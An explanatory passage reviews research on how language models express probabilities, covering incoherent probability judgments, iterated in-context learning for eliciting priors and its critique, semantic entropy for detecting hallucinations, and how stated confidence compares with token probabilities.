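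Pulling every answer towards 0.5 would produce this pattern. Suppose the underlying probabilities are coherent, but the model states 0.8 times each one plus 0.1:

| Event | Underlying probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Cold | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Cold without rain | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Either | 0.6 | 0.58 |

The first sum is 0.42 + 0.34 - 0.18 - 0.58 = 0, because the distortions cancel. The second is 0.42 + 0.26 - 0.58 = 0.10. A coherence test that used only the first sum would miss the problem.

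Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, originally a theory of human judgment. In this theory, a person imagines a few cases, counts how often the event happens and combines the count with a prior centred on 0.5. With eight imagined cases and a uniform prior, the average answer is 0.8 times the underlying probability plus 0.1, so the judgments are incoherent as a set even though each one is Bayesian.

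The data do not establish that language models work this way. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, predicts the same pattern. The models were also incoherent at temperature 0, so the errors don't require literal random sampling.

### Recovering a prior from a chain of answers

Psychologists have a method for finding people's priors without asking for them directly. Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied it to GPT-4. For a coin, the method works as follows:

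1. Tell the model how many of ten tosses landed heads.
2. Ask it to predict the number of heads in 100 further tosses of the same coin.
3. Treat the answer as the coin's bias, simulate ten new tosses with that bias, and return to step 1.

If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior over the bias, this procedure is a form of Gibbs sampling. Each round draws a bias from the posterior and then draws new data from that bias. The prior is the stationary distribution of this process, so after enough rounds the answers are draws from the prior, whatever the starting data.

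Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. The coin answers clustered near 0% and 100% heads, as in experiments with people. In a separate task about causes and effects, they checked the recovered prior against further answers from GPT-4. The recovered prior fitted those answers slightly better than a uniform prior in one version of the task (a typical error of 0.19 against 0.21) and slightly worse in the other (0.27 against 0.26).

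### A prior that is not there

Cui and Yu (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that the coin result could arise without any such prior. Suppose the model always repeats the observed frequency, so after seeing seven heads in ten tosses it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten tosses then come from a coin with a 0.7 probability of heads, and the number of heads drifts up and down by chance.

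The drift stops only at zero or ten heads. After ten heads, the model predicts 100 heads in 100 tosses, and every later toss lands heads. After nine heads, the chance of ten heads in the next round is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Every chain eventually reaches zero or ten heads and stays there, so the final answers suggest a belief that all coins are completely biased.

Since the prediction always equals the last frequency, the expected number of heads stays the same from round to round. If a chain starts with k heads and has probability P of ending at ten heads, the expected final number is 10P. This must equal k, so P = k/10. For example, chains that start with three heads end at all heads 30% of the time.

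This gives Cui and Yu their test: start chains from different numbers of heads and compare the final distributions. A model that samples from a posterior should reach the same distribution each time, while the final answers of a model that repeats frequencies depend on the start. They tested six models at temperature 1:

| Model | Where the coin chains ended |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | At either end, with chances close to k/10 |
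| GPT-4o | Almost always at all heads |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tended to avoid all heads |
| Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Spread around 50% heads, whatever the start |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mostly at low shares of heads, whatever the start |

GPT-4o mini clearly failed. GPT-4o gave similar results from every start, but only because it avoided predicting zero heads, which left all heads as the only outcome where a chain could stop. Cui and Yu don't interpret this as a belief that coins always land heads. They didn't test GPT-4 Turbo, the version in the original study, so it's unclear whether that model's recovered prior is real.

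If a model's chains depend on where they start, the method has failed, but a model can pass this test and still yield the wrong prior. Suppose it has a uniform prior over the coin's bias and always states Laplace's forecast, (k + 1)/12, instead of drawing from its posterior. Its chains never get stuck, and they reach the same distribution from any start. But that distribution has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the uniform prior, so the method would report a prior that is too narrow.

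### Semantic entropy

Repeated samples can still help to identify unreliable answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, look for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that they change from one sample to the next. Their method samples ten answers, groups those with the same meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups:

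SE = -sum_c P(c) ln P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of group c. The standard version calculates the shares from token probabilities, while a simpler version counts answers. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.

Suppose ten answers to a question about the capital of France are "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital is Paris" three times. Treating each wording as a different answer gives an entropy of 1.09, which suggests considerable uncertainty. All ten have the same meaning, so the semantic entropy is 0. If six of the ten had said Paris and four Lyon, it would be

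-0.6 ln 0.6 - 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models. They measured its success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings.

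Grouping can go wrong. Asked when a television service launched, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. These answers agree, but the method put them in separate groups, which gives an entropy of 0.64 when calculated from the counts.

More seriously, semantic entropy can't detect an error the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues don't aim to detect such errors, but post-training may make them more common. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from a post-trained model. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. The entropy of the individual token distributions did slightly better, at 0.60.

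The size of the problem depends on the model. The share of questions where all sampled answers fell into a single group was 1% for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% for the post-trained version, but only 1% for a post-trained Mistral model. Raising the temperature to 1.5 didn't help much in the main test, where the share was still 38%.

Low semantic entropy also doesn't mean an event is nearly certain. If a model gives "rain" as its best guess a hundred times, the entropy of its answers is zero, even if the chance of rain is 70%.

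### Stated confidence and sampled answers

Asking a model how confident it is could reveal uncertainty that its repeated answers don't show. The evidence from 2026 is mixed, partly because studies measure different things. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared post-trained models' stated confidence with their token probabilities on the same multiple-choice questions. Average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the token-based figure and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

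In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence separated right from wrong answers to 100 trivia questions much better than agreement with three further samples did. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for another, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. One reason is that the samples sometimes shared the same mistake. All three agreed with the wrong answer in four of the first model's nine errors and two of the second's eight.

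These findings are compatible, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. A model that states 99% confidence in every right answer and 95% in every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1 but is badly overconfident about its errors. Meyer and colleagues' AUROC scores are also imprecise, because they rest on only 17 errors. Rewording the request for confidence changed whether an answer passed an 80% threshold in 4% to 9% of cases.

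Token probabilities and stated confidence can change differently during one conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model answered trivia questions over two turns. In 172 of 200 cases in one test, the probability of its answer rose but its stated confidence did not, and in 51 of those cases its stated confidence fell. The pattern depended on the model, and Phi-4's stated confidence moved in the opposite direction.
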